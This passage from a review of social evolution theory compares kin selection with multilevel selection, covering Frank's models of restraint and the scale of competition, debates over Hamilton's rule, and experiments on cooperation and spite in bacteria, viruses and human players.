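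Contextual analysis also requires deciding which individuals and groups to compare. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild*, which draws on 19 years of observations, measured each animal's social behaviour relative to its own group in the same year, but each group's behaviour relative to all groups in all years. According to the study, the results are sensitive to this choice of scale, so researchers should base it on how competition works in the species.

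### The case for each account

The dispute between kin selection and group selection began as a disagreement about nature. Until the 1960s, many biologists assumed that selection would easily produce traits for the good of the group. According to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, kin selection theory began as an alternative to group selection, and this helped divide biologists into camps. Group selection models from the 1970s onward dropped the earlier assumption and included selection within groups, which often works against cooperation.

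David Sloan Wilson and E. O. Wilson argued for multilevel selection in a 2007 article on the foundations of sociobiology. They wrote that selfish individuals outcompete altruists within a group, but groups of altruists outcompete groups of selfish individuals, and that a theory of social behaviour should begin with this conflict. They thought biologists had rejected group selection too quickly in the 1960s. They also argued that group selection explains how cells came to form organisms and insects to form colonies, because in both cases competition between groups came to outweigh competition within them.

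The multilevel account shows directly that restraint loses inside every group and can spread only because groups differ, which the relatedness in Hamilton's rule does not. The sex ratios of fig wasps also fit the multilevel account well. A mother that produces fewer sons does worse than the other mothers in her fig, but the fig sends out more mated daughters. Relatedness between the mothers also explains these sex ratios.

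In 2007, Stuart West, Ashleigh Griffin and Andy Gardner separated "old" group selection, in which whole groups die out and others replace them, from "new" group selection, in which productive groups send more offspring into a mixed population. They accepted that models of new group selection and kin selection are mathematically equivalent, but argued that kin selection models are easier to build and to apply to particular species. They also argued that the language of group selection had caused confusion. For example, it led people to think that selection between groups makes groups into well-designed units, which follows only if competition within groups almost disappears.

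Most predictions in the preceding sections came from formulas that contain relatedness, which supports the argument that kin selection is the more useful account. But the multilevel formula, which uses variances, gives the same predictions, and selection between groups is easier to picture when whole groups split or die, as in the simulations of Doekes and Hermsen.

By the 2010s, many participants in the debate regarded the equivalence of kin selection and multilevel selection as settled. *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection* (2017), on David Sloan Wilson's website, says that authors in the 1960s almost had to declare that they were not invoking group selection, whereas authors now almost have to acknowledge that the theories are equivalent. *Price's equation made clear* describes kin and group selection as two ways of looking at the same process and calls the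 long debate "largely over nothing".

Researchers who study the models are more cautious. Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies of such models, of which 68 discussed equivalence:

| Position on equivalence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Equivalent, without reservations | 12 |
| Mathematically equivalent, but different as explanations | 14 |
| Depends on the case or the assumptions | 39 |
| Not equivalent | 3 |

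One person classified all the studies, and the search left out much work on kin selection that doesn't mention groups. But the distribution is so uneven that moderate errors wouldn't change the result. Few researchers deny that the models can agree, but most think they agree only under certain conditions.

### Frank's objection to groups as a cause

Frank sides with neither kin selection nor multilevel selection. In his view, the causes are the scale on which similar individuals interact and the scale on which they compete. "Group" is a convenient label when one boundary encloses both interaction and competition, but it is misleading when no such boundary exists.

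If r is 0.5, half of the variation lies between groups and the variance formula predicts a restraint of 0.5. But in his model of the contest for shares, restraint is only 0.33 when the contest is fully global. When individuals live on a plane without groups, the result also depends on where the researcher draws the boundary. Doekes and Hermsen had to try circles of many sizes to find the scale at which selection favoured helping.

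The variance formula also fails when a group contains more than one class of individual. Frank adds a second class to the commons, whose members use the resource but don't compete for shares, and whose success depends only on the state of the resource. Dependent young that live on what the adults leave would be an example. Let φ be the importance of this class for passing on the trait, relative to that of the competitors. Importance here combines the class's contribution to the future population with how reliably it transmits the trait. The stable value is then

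z* = (1 − r)/(1 + φr)

If r is 0.5, the results are:

| φ | Competitiveness | Restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The variation within and between groups of competitors is the same in all three rows. Restraint rises because more of the trait's transmission goes through individuals that gain nothing from competition. Frank argues that these factors are hard to interpret in terms of groups, whereas a model that follows each class's contribution can include them directly.

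The label "kin selection" has limits too, because the model of the commons also covers partners of different species, such as bacteria and yeast that share a resource. Frank distinguishes two ways of counting offspring in kin selection. One assigns each offspring to its parent, and the other to the individual whose behaviour caused it. He considers the first more general because it can handle several actors at once, but many people find the second more intuitive.

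### Groups that compete with similar groups

The between-group term in the example depends on the assumption that each group competes with the whole population. In the ring of groups modelled by Akdeniz and van Veelen, cooperation needs a larger benefit if new groups replace only their neighbours, which migration has made similar, than if they can replace any group. Their general condition covers everything in between:

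b/c > (p/q) × (1 − r₀)/[n(r₀ − r_c)]

Here p/q is how often individuals reproduce relative to groups, n is group size, r₀ is relatedness within a group, and r_c is the average relatedness to members of the group that a new group replaces. The term r_c is the group-level counterpart of similarity to one's rivals, and it is zero if groups compete with the whole population.

The earlier example assumed groups of ten, individuals that reproduce ten times as often as groups, r₀ = 0.5, and a relatedness of 0.3 to neighbouring groups. With these values, cooperation evolves under global competition if the benefit exceeds the cost, and under local competition if it exceeds 2.5 times the cost. If half of the competition between groups is with neighbours and the rest is with unrelated groups, the benefit must exceed 1.4 times the cost.

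For both replacement rules, larger groups and more migration make cooperation harder, and a larger number of groups makes it easier. The difference between the rules disappears when individuals hardly ever move, because almost every group then contains only one type, and when they move constantly, because neighbouring groups are then no more alike than distant ones. The formulas assume weak selection, but simulations with stronger selection gave a similar gap between the rules.

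Field researchers usually judge whether group selection could have favoured cooperation by measuring F_ST, the share of genetic variation that lies between groups. The gain to the group, relative to the cost to the individual, must then exceed (1 − F_ST)/F_ST, which equals V_w/V_b, the ratio of within-group to between-group variance. With an F_ST of 0.05, the gain must be more than 19 times the cost. This threshold assumes that groups compete globally, which Akdeniz and van Veelen consider unlikely for most human societies. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, wars take place within the same ethnic group. The Shilluk live in settlements along the west bank of the Nile, and their feuds usually break out between direct neighbours.

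Measuring the gain directly doesn't remove the problem, because cooperative groups with cooperative neighbours grow less than they would among weaker rivals. A simple regression of growth on cooperation therefore underestimates the benefit. Researchers would also need data on the composition of neighbouring groups and how closely related the groups are.

In humans, norms and conformity can make group members more alike in behaviour than they are genetically, which raises the behavioural correlation within groups. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, note that cancellation also applies to cultural groups, and makes it harder, but not impossible, for costly cooperation to evolve.

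### How general Hamilton's rule is

The proof that the two accounts agree assumed that the benefit increases linearly with the number of cooperators. Biologists disagree about how much of the agreement holds without that assumption. In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and E. O. Wilson wrote that Hamilton's rule almost never holds. The next year, more than a hundred biologists replied that inclusive fitness, the quantity behind the rule, is as general as the theory of natural selection itself.

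Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, argues that group selection and inclusive fitness aren't generally equivalent, although both camps in the older dispute accept that they are. He distinguishes kin selection, a process, from Hamilton's rule, a formula. Group members can be alike for reasons other than common descent, so group selection isn't always kin selection. Hamilton's rule can also give the wrong direction of selection among relatives, for example if cooperation is beneficial only when enough others cooperate. One can always choose values of b and c to make the rule hold, but van Veelen thinks that such values no longer describe benefits and costs.

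Frank's joint venture illustrates the problem. Each partner gives up a resource worth 1 to contribute, and gets 4 only if the other contributes too. Suppose the pairwise correlation between partners is 0.1. The standard method finds b and c by fitting a straight-line regression to fitness:

| Share that contribute | b | c | Does rb exceed c? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.69 | 0.31 | No |
| 17% | 0.91 | 0.09 | Equal |
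| 50% | 2.00 | −1.00 | Yes |

Hamilton's rule gives the correct direction of selection in every case, but the benefit almost triples and the cost becomes negative, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

*The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) offers a family of rules instead, one for each way in which fitness can depend on the two partners' behaviour. The rule that suits the joint venture is one that David Queller proposed in 1985. It adds a benefit that arises only if both partners cooperate, and multiplies it by its own relatedness coefficient, (1 − r)p̄ + r, where p̄ is the share of the population that cooperates. The joint venture has a cost of 1, a joint benefit of 4 and no other benefit, so contributing spreads if 4[(1 − r)p̄ + r] > 1. The cost and benefit now stay constant. When contributors are very rare, r must exceed 1/4 for contributing to spread,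 as we found earlier. If r is 0.1, contributing spreads only if more than a sixth of the population already contributes.

Van Veelen also argues that always giving the correct direction of selection does not make the usual rule special, because the same regression method also gives the correct direction when it leaves out the partner and treats contributing as a private trait. He proposes that researchers choose the rule whose costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes, and that they measure how fitness depends on behaviour instead of testing whether Hamilton's rule holds.

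Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes the framework but points out a limit it shares with the older method. Both start from the numbers of offspring, so they explain a change that is already known rather than predict it. *Queller's separation condition explained and defended*, a reply to earlier criticism by van Veelen and colleagues, argues that kin selection and multilevel selection have the same limitations because both rest on the same kind of statistical description. If so, nonlinear effects are no reason to prefer one account to the other.

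Other critics accept relatedness but want to count offspring differently. Inclusive fitness leaves out the offspring that an individual owes to help from others. Fromhage and Jennions objected that a termite queen, who can't reproduce without workers, would then have an inclusive fitness of zero. They proposed counting all of an individual's own offspring as well as its effects on relatives. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) reply that the standard method removes only the help that departs from the population average, so the queen keeps her offspring. The proposed measure also counts some offspring twice. If siblings each give up 1 offspring to create 1.5 for their siblings, the correct gain is 0.75, which is less than the 1 given up, so helping dies out. With double counting, the gain would be 1.5 and helping would appear to spread. Fromhage and Jennions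 knew of this problem and proposed a correction, but Wild and West argue that the corrected measure is no better than the standard one.

Wild and West also defend Hamilton's rule for joint benefits. They assume weak selection and divide the joint benefit equally between partners. For the joint venture in a fully mixed population, this gives b = 2 and c = −1, the same values as in the table for a population in which half contribute. If the population mixes less, competition between neighbours lowers b and raises c. Their condition shows whether contributors will be more common than non-contributors in the long run but, unlike Queller's rule, not whether contributing can spread when it is rare. A researcher who measured costs and benefits only in a population where half the individuals contribute would conclude that selection favours contributing and miss that the first few contributors die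 out.

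## Experiments with bacteria and viruses

In the laboratory, researchers can vary the behavioural correlation r and the scale of competition s separately by choosing which bacteria share a test tube and which tubes supply the next generation. In nature, the two usually change together. Bacteria also divide so fast that selection can act over dozens of generations within a few weeks.

### Bacteria that share an iron scavenger

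In 2004 Ashleigh Griffin, Stuart West and Angus Buckling published an experiment that follows Frank's model closely. They used *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that often infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis. It needs iron, but most of the iron around it is insoluble or bound to the host's molecules. The cells therefore release siderophores, molecules that pick up iron and carry it into a cell. Any nearby cell can absorb them, including cells that make none, so they are a public good.

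The researchers used a strain that makes the siderophore pyoverdin and a mutant that doesn't. Pyoverdin is green, so they could tell the two apart by the colour of their colonies. Preliminary tests showed that pyoverdin production has the features of a commons. In a medium rich in iron, the mutant outgrew the producer, so making pyoverdin slows growth. When the researchers added a human protein that binds iron, cultures with producers grew denser than cultures without them, and the mutant grew better alongside producers than alone.

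Each population had twelve tubes and started with equal numbers of producers and non-producers. Griffin and her colleagues varied two things:

- **Correlation.** In half of the populations, a single clone founded each tube, so a tube contained only producers or only non-producers. In the other half, two clones founded each tube, at first one of each type.
- **Scale of competition.** For global competition, the researchers mixed the contents of all twelve tubes and picked colonies at random from the mixture, so a tube that grew more supplied more of the next generation. For local competition, they took the same number of colonies from every tube, so a tube gained nothing by growing more.

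Each of the four combinations had four populations. The experiment ran for six rounds of growth, each lasting 24 hours, or about seven generations.

The correlation and the scale of competition both strongly affected the final proportion of producers. The F value compares the variation that a factor explains with the unexplained variation, and is around 1 if the factor has no effect. It was 73.6 for the correlation, 44.8 for the scale of competition, and 7.4 for their interaction (p = 0.019). Together, they explained 94% of the variation.

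Producers increased only when single clones founded the tubes and competition was global. With single clones and local competition, their proportion stayed about the same. With two clones per tube, non-producers increased whether competition was local or global.

We can reproduce this pattern with fitness values that Kümmerli, van den Berg and colleagues (2010), in *Repression of competition favours cooperation*, list for the 2004 study. A tube of non-producers grew 63% as much as a tube of producers, and a mixed tube grew 99% as much. In a tube that started with equal numbers, non-producers ended up 1.78 times as common as producers. Suppose half of the clones are producers and, where two clones share a tube, they pair at random. After one round, producers make up the following share of the population:

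| | Global competition | Local competition |
|---|---|---|
| One clone per tube | 61% | 50% |
| Two clones per tube | 47% | 43% |

Having one clone instead of two adds 14 percentage points under global competition but only 7 under local competition. This matches Frank's model, which predicts that correlation matters less when competition is more local.

Griffin and her colleagues compared their results with Frank's curves for r = 0.25 and r = 0.75. Both factors and their interaction had effects in the predicted direction. However, the curves fall to zero restraint when competition is fully local, whereas producers held steady in single-clone tubes. In those tubes r is 1, not 0.75, and the formula gives zero divided by zero when r and s are both 1. Non-producers had no producers to exploit, and producers gained nothing from growing faster. Part of the interaction therefore comes from a treatment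 in which selection had almost nothing to act on.

Because the researchers controlled both factors, the experiment clearly shows that each has its own effect. It doesn't show which values of r and s occur in nature. It also doesn't test Frank's prediction of the stable amount of pyoverdin a cell should make, because each strain either makes pyoverdin or doesn't. With only two levels of each factor, it can't test the shape of the curves either. "Local" and "global" were also relative, since about a twelfth of a cell's rivals still came from its own tube when the researchers pooled twelve tubes.

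The bacteria harm their hosts more when they make siderophores, so cooperation increases virulence. In the parasites discussed earlier, cooperation meant restraint, which reduced harm. Griffin and her colleagues suggested that a health programme reducing transmission between patients might make competition more local and so select for less cooperative, milder bacteria. This assumes that the programme leaves relatedness unchanged.

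The effect of relatedness also appears in living hosts. *Kin selection, quorum sensing and virulence in pathogenic bacteria* describes a mouse experiment on quorum sensing, the use of chemical signals by bacteria to control the release of shared substances. When normal bacteria and a mutant that doesn't respond to the signals infected separate mice, the normal strain grew better and took over the whole population. When both infected the same mice, the mutant used the normal strain's secretions and became more common. The experiment varied only relatedness, so it did not test the effect of s.

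### Moving in groups and equal chances of reproduction

In *Limited Dispersal, Budding Dispersal, and Cooperation*, Kümmerli, Gardner and colleagues (2009) used the same siderophore to test Taylor's result that limited dispersal doesn't help cooperation in the simplest case. Limited dispersal increased relatedness among interacting bacteria, but it also increased competition between relatives, and producers gained no advantage. Producers did gain an advantage under budding dispersal, in which the bacteria dispersed in groups.

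Producers had no advantage under limited dispersal, as Taylor's model predicts, but this result can't show that the two effects cancel exactly. Making siderophores greatly reduced their fitness in this experiment, so a small remaining advantage might not have been enough to help them.

We can estimate how high from two numbers in the later study. The benefit b is how much more a tube of producers grows than a tube of non-producers, as a share of the producers' growth. The cost c, in the same units, is how much non-producers outnumber producers at the end in a mixed tube that started with equal numbers of each.

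If half of all founding clones are producers, a correlation of r means that r/2 of the tubes contain only producers, r/2 contain only non-producers, and 1 − r are mixed. Under global competition, producers gain rb/2 from the unmixed tubes and lose (1 − r)c in the mixed ones. They therefore increase if r is greater than 2c/(b + 2c):

| Experiment | b | c | Correlation that producers need |
|---|---|---|---|
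| Griffin, West and Buckling, 2004 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Kümmerli and colleagues, 2009 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Kümmerli and colleagues, 2010 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| Engineered bacteria (Chuang and colleagues, 2009) | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

When two clones meet at random, the correlation within groups is about 0.5. This was too low to favour siderophore producers in the 2004 and 2009 experiments, and close to the threshold in the 2010 experiment, although all three used the same kind of bacteria and the same siderophore.

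In the engineered bacteria, the cooperators' overall share rose even though their share fell in every mixed culture, as happened with the prudent individuals in the two-patch example. Kümmerli and colleagues think this is unlikely in nature. Cells that make more siderophore help their group more but also lose more fitness themselves, so a large benefit to the group usually comes with a large loss to the cell.

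#### Removing competition within the group

The 2010 experiment tested what happens when group members can't gain at each other's expense, as when policing is complete. Each population had 18 tubes, each founded by two colonies. At the start, six tubes held only producers, six held only non-producers and six held a mixture. After each round, the researchers chose founders for new tubes from the plates, and plates with more growth were more likely to be chosen.

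In the control, a mixed plate supplied producers and non-producers in proportion to their numbers. In the equal-chance treatment, each type had an equal chance of being supplied however common it was, so exploiting a neighbour brought no advantage. After twelve rounds, producers made up 96% of the population in the equal-chance treatment and 36% in the control (p = 0.027). Three of the four equal-chance populations consisted only of producers, and the fourth was 83% producers.

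Relatedness was about 0.49 in both treatments, so the difference came from removing the fitness disadvantage of cooperating, not from greater similarity. The researchers imposed the equal chances, so the bacteria used no resources to enforce them. The experiment therefore supports Frank's claim that repressing competition favours cooperation, but doesn't test whether policing would evolve.

The control average comes from only three populations. The researchers excluded the fourth because a new type of producer appeared in it, presumably through mutation, so it no longer gave a fair comparison between the two strains. The new type grew about twice as densely on its own and outcompeted non-producers even in mixed tubes. The researchers had not seen such a mutant in their earlier experiments, but it shows that producers can escape exploitation without any change in r or s.

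### Toxins and the scale of competition

Local competition should also favour spite. Inglis, Roberts and colleagues tested this in *Spite and the Scale of Competition in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (2011), using nearly the same design as Griffin and her colleagues. A strain that releases a toxin competed with a strain that the toxin kills.

Inglis and colleagues first extended the theory, because earlier models had assumed that the gene for the toxin was extremely rare. Suppose the toxin costs producers 1% of their growth and costs sensitive cells in the same group 10%. If two clones found each group at random, the fitness of producers, compared with the average of their competitors, is higher or lower by the following amounts:

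| Producers in the whole population | Local competition | Global competition |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +4.5% | −0.9% |
| 10% | +4.1% | 0 |
| 50% | +2.3% | +2.0% |
| 90% | +0.5% | +0.8% |

Rare toxin producers need local competition to spread, because otherwise most of the benefit of killing a rival goes to cells that don't carry the toxin gene. When producers are common, many of the cells that benefit are also carriers, so the gene can spread even under global competition. If only one clone founds each group, the toxin never reaches a susceptible cell and producers can't gain from making it.

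The researchers started the main experiment with 50% producers, a frequency at which the model predicts little difference between local and global competition. After five rounds with six replicates, producers did better under local competition than under global competition (F = 6.08, p = 0.015), and much better in tubes with two clones than in tubes with one (F = 43.16, p < 0.0001). The interaction between scale of competition and number of clones was not significant. With two clones, producers gained at both scales. With one clone, the sensitive strain took over every population under global competition, and neither strain gained under local competition.

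The conditions that favoured toxin producers were nearly the opposite of those that favoured siderophore producers. But the evidence on the scale of competition is weaker than the evidence on relatedness, because some of the measured effect of scale has nothing to do with spite. The effect of scale tended to be larger in the single-clone tubes, where the toxin killed no cells. Local competition helped producers in those tubes only because it removed the advantage the sensitive strain gained by growing faster.

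Because the two strains also differ in other genes, the researchers tested a mutant of the producer that makes no toxin. It had no such advantage over the sensitive strain, so the toxin explains most of the difference. In separate tests, producers could invade from a starting share of 1%, but not at the very lowest frequencies, and they had the largest advantage when the two strains were equally common. This fits the prediction that spite is most favoured at an intermediate proportion of kin.

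In an earlier experiment, Vigneux and colleagues (2008) varied migration among *Xenorhabdus*, bacteria that nematode worms carry into insects. Bacteria from the same insect inhibited each other's growth only when migration was high, and the parasites were more virulent when migration was low. Gardner's model of toxins predicts this, but migration changes both relatedness and the scale of competition, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

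A single population can also face both kinds of selection. Inglis, Brown and Buckling point out in *Spite Versus Cheats* that the same conditions can favour both toxin production and cheating on siderophores. Biologists therefore need to know which trait responds more before they can predict whether an infection with several strains will become milder.

### Restraint in viruses

The experiments with bacteria tested helping and harming. Viruses, like other parasites, provide a test of restraint itself.

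In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues studied T4, a virus that kills the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, in a large network of separate cultures. They controlled how viruses and bacteria migrated between the cultures. When migration was restricted to certain routes between nearby cultures, prudent viruses came to dominate. When a migrant could reach any culture, rapacious viruses evolved. The rapacious type displaced the prudent type when they shared a culture, but the prudent type produced more viruses when alone, which made this a tragedy of the commons. Using the same virus, Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues again found that restricted migration favours less infectious viruses (*Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations*, 2010).

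This result seems to conflict with Taylor's cancellation, since restricted migration should also make relatives compete. One likely reason is that viruses can destroy their local hosts, as in the simulations where Lion and Boots found restraint. Prudent viruses keep more hosts available and can send out more migrants, so group output isn't fixed. But Kerr and colleagues changed only the migration pattern, which affects both r and s, so their experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

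An experiment with a virus of insects gave a similar result. Boots and Mealor (2007), in *Local Interactions Select for Lower Pathogen Infectivity*, varied how far hosts could move by keeping larvae of the moth *Plodia interpunctella*, which eat their way through their food, in soft or hard jelly. According to Yong (2008), in *Viruses evolve to be more infectious in well-connected populations*, larvae in hard jelly moved less and kept meeting the same neighbours. After 40 weeks, or eight moth generations, the virus from the hard jelly was a third as infectious as the virus from the soft jelly.

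Yong suggests that air travel could similarly favour more infectious human diseases. The experiment supports the direction of this effect, but moth larvae in jelly differ greatly from human populations, where immunity and medical treatment also affect which viruses spread.

#### When hosts are scarce

Leggett, Wild and colleagues (2017) point out in *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* that Boots and Mealor measured the virus's infectivity but not how fast it killed or how well it competed. A virus can transmit little either because it exploits its host slowly or because it kills so fast that it produces few offspring.

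To separate the effects of relatedness and host supply, researchers used two types of a virus that infects *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. One type killed its host in about 29 minutes and the other in about 37. The fast type won when both infected the same cell, but transmitted less well to new hosts. Each of the 24 populations had twelve cultures, each founded by one or two virus clones. Half of the populations grew for 8 hours between transfers and half for 24 hours, by which time hosts were scarcer. After each round, the researchers pooled all the cultures of a population, so competition was always global.

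After three rounds, or about 20 virus generations, the results were as follows:

- When hosts were scarce, selection favoured fast killing (about 28 minutes) whether relatedness was high or low.
- When hosts were plentiful and relatedness was high, the viruses killed more slowly (about 31 minutes).

Host supply thus had a larger effect than relatedness and could completely hide the effect of relatedness. Leggett and colleagues interpret the fast killers as prudent in a sense, because they transmit less and so use up hosts more slowly. However, fast killing and low transmission already went together in the starting strains, so selection couldn't act on viruses that killed slowly and transmitted little. They also added about a million viruses for every bacterium so that several would infect each cell. These conditions favour competition inside hosts more than most natural infections do.

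#### A virus that can stay in its host

The phage lambda, another virus of *E. coli*, can kill a cell at once or insert itself into the cell's genome, so that the cell passes the virus on when it divides. *Spatial Structure, Transmission Modes and the Evolution of Viral Exploitation Strategies* (Berngruber, Lion and Gandon, 2015) compared the normal virus, which killed about 40% of newly infected cells, with a virulent mutant that killed 96%. The researchers put equal numbers of cells infected with each virus onto a layer of uninfected bacteria, then left the layer alone or disturbed it to different degrees.

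In an undisturbed layer, the mutant's fitness relative to the normal virus dropped about a hundredfold after the first day. When the researchers added liquid and mixed the layer for 24 hours, the mutant's relative fitness rose about fivefold, a difference of about 500-fold between the two conditions. Intermediate amounts of mixing gave results in between.

Spatial structure protected the prudent virus, which exploits its hosts slowly, partly because cells that carry it resist further infection. The mutant therefore had few susceptible hosts within reach unless mixing carried it to new ones. This advantage is more specific than similarity between neighbours, and Frank's r and s don't describe it directly.

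### Rare cheats gain the most

Most of these experiments started with equal numbers of two types, but the advantage of not cooperating can depend on how common non-cooperators are. In the simplest theory it doesn't, because both types benefit equally from a more cooperative population. *Frequency Dependence and Cooperation* (Ross-Gillespie, Gardner and colleagues, 2007) identifies two situations in which it does, if the two types differ strongly.

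One case is a population with partial mixing, so that producers receive more of the shared good than non-producers. In the illustration, producers grow half as fast as non-producers that receive the same amount. If r is 0.25, the fitness of non-producers relative to producers is 1.46 when 10% of the population are non-producers, 1.20 when half are, and 0.46 when 90% are. Non-producers therefore spread until they make up two-thirds of the population, and then the two types coexist.

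The other situation arises when cultures with more producers grow more. Non-producers, which grow faster than producers, then have more rounds of division in which to increase their share of the population. Ross-Gillespie and colleagues tested this with three pairs of *P. aeruginosa* strains in cultures shaken to limit the effect of spatial structure. As predicted, when non-producers were more common at the start, they had a smaller advantage and the whole culture grew less. Shortening the growth period weakened the effect of starting frequency.

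An experiment that starts with 50% producers can therefore give a different result from one that starts with a few mutants. Producers that decline from 50% won't necessarily disappear, and even if they resist non-producers at 50%, a rare non-producer might still invade.

Luján, Gómez and Buckling (2015), in *Siderophore cooperation of the bacterium Pseudomonas fluorescens in soil*, grew siderophore producers and non-producers in compost. Non-producers could invade when rare but couldn't displace the producers, so the two seem able to coexist in soil. Non-producers did better when the researchers shook the soil with water, which suggests that soil structure normally limits their access to other cells' siderophores.

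### When the shared good is partly private or costs little

The models also assume that group members can use the good freely and that making it lowers the producer's fitness, but neither is always true, even for siderophores. Sathe, Mathew and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic architecture constrains exploitation of siderophore cooperation in the bacterium Burkholderia cenocepacia*, found that mutants that can't make this species' main siderophore can't use what other cells make either. The genes for making it and for the receptor that absorbs it are linked, so a mutation that stops production also interferes with uptake. A cell therefore can't easily stop producing the siderophore and rely on its neighbours' supply, so cooperation can persist even if those neighbours are unrelated.

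Sexton and Schuster (2017), in *Nutrient limitation determines the fitness of cheaters in bacterial siderophore cooperation*, showed that making pyoverdin lowers a *P. aeruginosa* cell's fitness only if the cell is short of carbon or nitrogen, which pyoverdin contains. Non-producers spread to high frequency when carbon limited growth but not when phosphorus did. The threshold of r calculated for one medium may therefore be wrong for another, even if the strains are identical.

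Uneven resources can also help maintain cooperation. *Resource heterogeneity and the evolution of public goods cooperation* describes an experiment in which siderophore production fell over 20 transfers when all the cultures in a population had the same resources, but stayed close to its original level when resources differed between cultures.

### Selection on other traits

Natural populations contain fewer cheats than we would expect from many of these experiments. According to *Selection on non-social traits limits the invasion of social cheats*, a survey of 345 natural isolates of *P. aeruginosa* found only eight that cheat on siderophores. High relatedness could explain this, but so could selection on other traits.

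*Bacterial cooperation in the wild and in the clinic* describes an experiment by Morgan and colleagues, who mixed producers and non-producers of a siderophore, starting with 1% non-producers. All competition was within the culture, so s was 1. The non-producers invaded, as the theory predicts. But when the researchers added a virus that attacks the bacteria, producers outcompeted non-producers. Bacteria needed a new mutation to resist the virus, and it was more likely to arise among the producers because there were more of them. The resistant producers then outgrew the rare non-producers, so cooperation survived although neither r nor s favoured it.

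This mechanism protects whichever type is common, including non-producers. It also requires strong selection for a new trait, so cheats should be able to spread again in a stable environment, where few beneficial mutations remain.

Cooperation may not return after it has been lost, even under conditions that favour it. Granato and Kümmerli (2017), in *The path to re-evolve cooperation is constrained in Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, started with bacteria that had evolved to make little pyoverdin and grew them for about 200 generations under conditions expected to favour higher production. None of the 720 clones they examined had returned to full production. Experiments that mix two existing strains can't reveal this limit, because the cooperative strain is present from the start.

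*Eco-evolutionary dynamics of massive, parallel bacteriophage outbreaks in compost communities* (2026) suggests that whole communities also evolve differently from pairs of species in a tube. Over 40 weeks in closed containers, one virus went through huge outbreaks without detectable genetic change. When the researchers let organisms move between communities, different versions of the virus exchanged genes, and new versions replaced the old ones. Many of the new mutations were in genes that the virus uses to recognise its hosts. The study didn't measure restraint, but it shows that migration can supply new genetic variants as well as change who competes with whom. Migration gave rapacious viruses in Kerr's network an advantage by letting them reach new hosts, and it might also have helped them to appear in the first place.

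## Experiments with people

Experiments with people test whether participants adjust their behaviour to the scale of competition. Money takes the place of offspring, and the researchers set the scale by deciding whose earnings a player has to beat. Unlike the experiments with bacteria, these can't show whether cooperation evolves genetically, because they usually last about an hour and the participants don't reproduce during them.

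If our ancestors sometimes competed mainly with their neighbours and sometimes with outsiders, selection could have favoured people who adjusted their behaviour accordingly. But anyone in an experiment who understands the rules and wants the prize will adjust too. A failure to adjust would therefore be stronger evidence against the theory than an adjustment would be for it.

### A prize for the best in the group or in the room

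West and colleagues had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of three for cash prizes. Under local competition, the best player in each group won a prize, and under global competition, the best players in the room won the prizes. *Cooperation and the scale of competition in humans* reports that the students cooperated less when competition was more local.

The payoffs from the earlier example, in which a helper loses 1 and the partner gains 3, show why this makes sense. If all three members help each other, each gains 4 per round. If one member never helps while the other two help everybody in the first round, the refuser gains 6 and the others gain 1 each. If those two then help only each other, they gain 2 per round and overtake the refuser in the fourth round. Players in a fully cooperative group elsewhere are ahead of the refuser after two rounds. In a three-round game,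 a refuser can therefore win a prize for the highest score in the group, but not if the prize is for the highest score in the room.

Both treatments rewarded rank, so a general reaction to tournaments can't explain the difference. However, a student who simply worked out how to win would have behaved the same way.

Local competition should also make people more willing to harm each other. Barker and Barclay tested this in *Local competition increases people's willingness to harm others* (2016). Players could spend money to make others lose more, and the prize went to the richest player either in each set of partners or in the whole session. Players did more harm under local competition, even when they had earned the money they spent, and aimed it at members of their own group. Barker told PsyPost that players spent their own money on harm when they competed with only a few others, but not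 when they competed with everyone. The study had 162 participants and did not measure their motives.

Cason, Riedl and colleagues (2026), in *Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour towards unknown others*, studied helping and harming together. Their 156 participants played in groups of six for 100 rounds. In each round, the computer paired the members of a group at random. One member of each pair saw the other's last three decisions and could then help them, hurt them or do neither. Players were paid according to their rank, either within their group or across several groups, and earned an average of 20 euros in both treatments.

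Under local competition, players often hurt others out of spite or in retaliation. Under global competition, they used this power mainly to punish those who didn't help, and they rewarded those who did. Punishment is a common explanation for cooperation among strangers, but in this experiment it supported cooperation only when players had rivals outside their group. The researchers treated each group as one observation because its members affect each other, according to the description of their data (2026). The comparison therefore has only 26 observations.

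Averages can also hide large differences between people. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, repeatedly let participants harm anonymous others at no cost to themselves. Most either did no harm or did as much as they could, and most behaved consistently over time. A rise in average harm under local competition may therefore come from a minority switching from one extreme to the other, whereas Frank's model describes a population in which everyone is close to a single stable value.

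Outside the laboratory, people also seem to treat members of their own group as rivals. *The nasty neighbour effect in humans* (Romano, Gross and De Dreu, 2024) studied two-person contests in 51 nations, in communities in Kenya and in online samples from the United Kingdom. People invested more against a member of their own group than against an outsider. They did so when they saw resources within the group as scarce, and especially against low-ranking members. The effect was independent of people's tendency to trust and cooperate more with their compatriots, so people can favour their group and still compete harder within it. Because the study compared opponents rather than scales of competition, it supports the theory only indirectly.

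### Contests between groups

A contest between groups rewards each member for what the whole group produces. Puurtinen and Mappes (2008), in *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, had 192 students at a Finnish university play a public goods game with and without such a contest. In each round, each member of a four-person group received 20 units of money and chose how much to invest in a shared project. The researchers doubled the total invested and divided it equally among the four. In the contest, they also paired groups at random. The group that had earned more received twice the difference in earnings, and the other group lost the same amount.

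For each additional unit that a player invests, earnings change as follows:

| | Without a contest | With a contest |
|---|---|---|
| The investor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Each other group member | +0.5 | +1 |
| Each member of the rival group | 0 | −0.5 |

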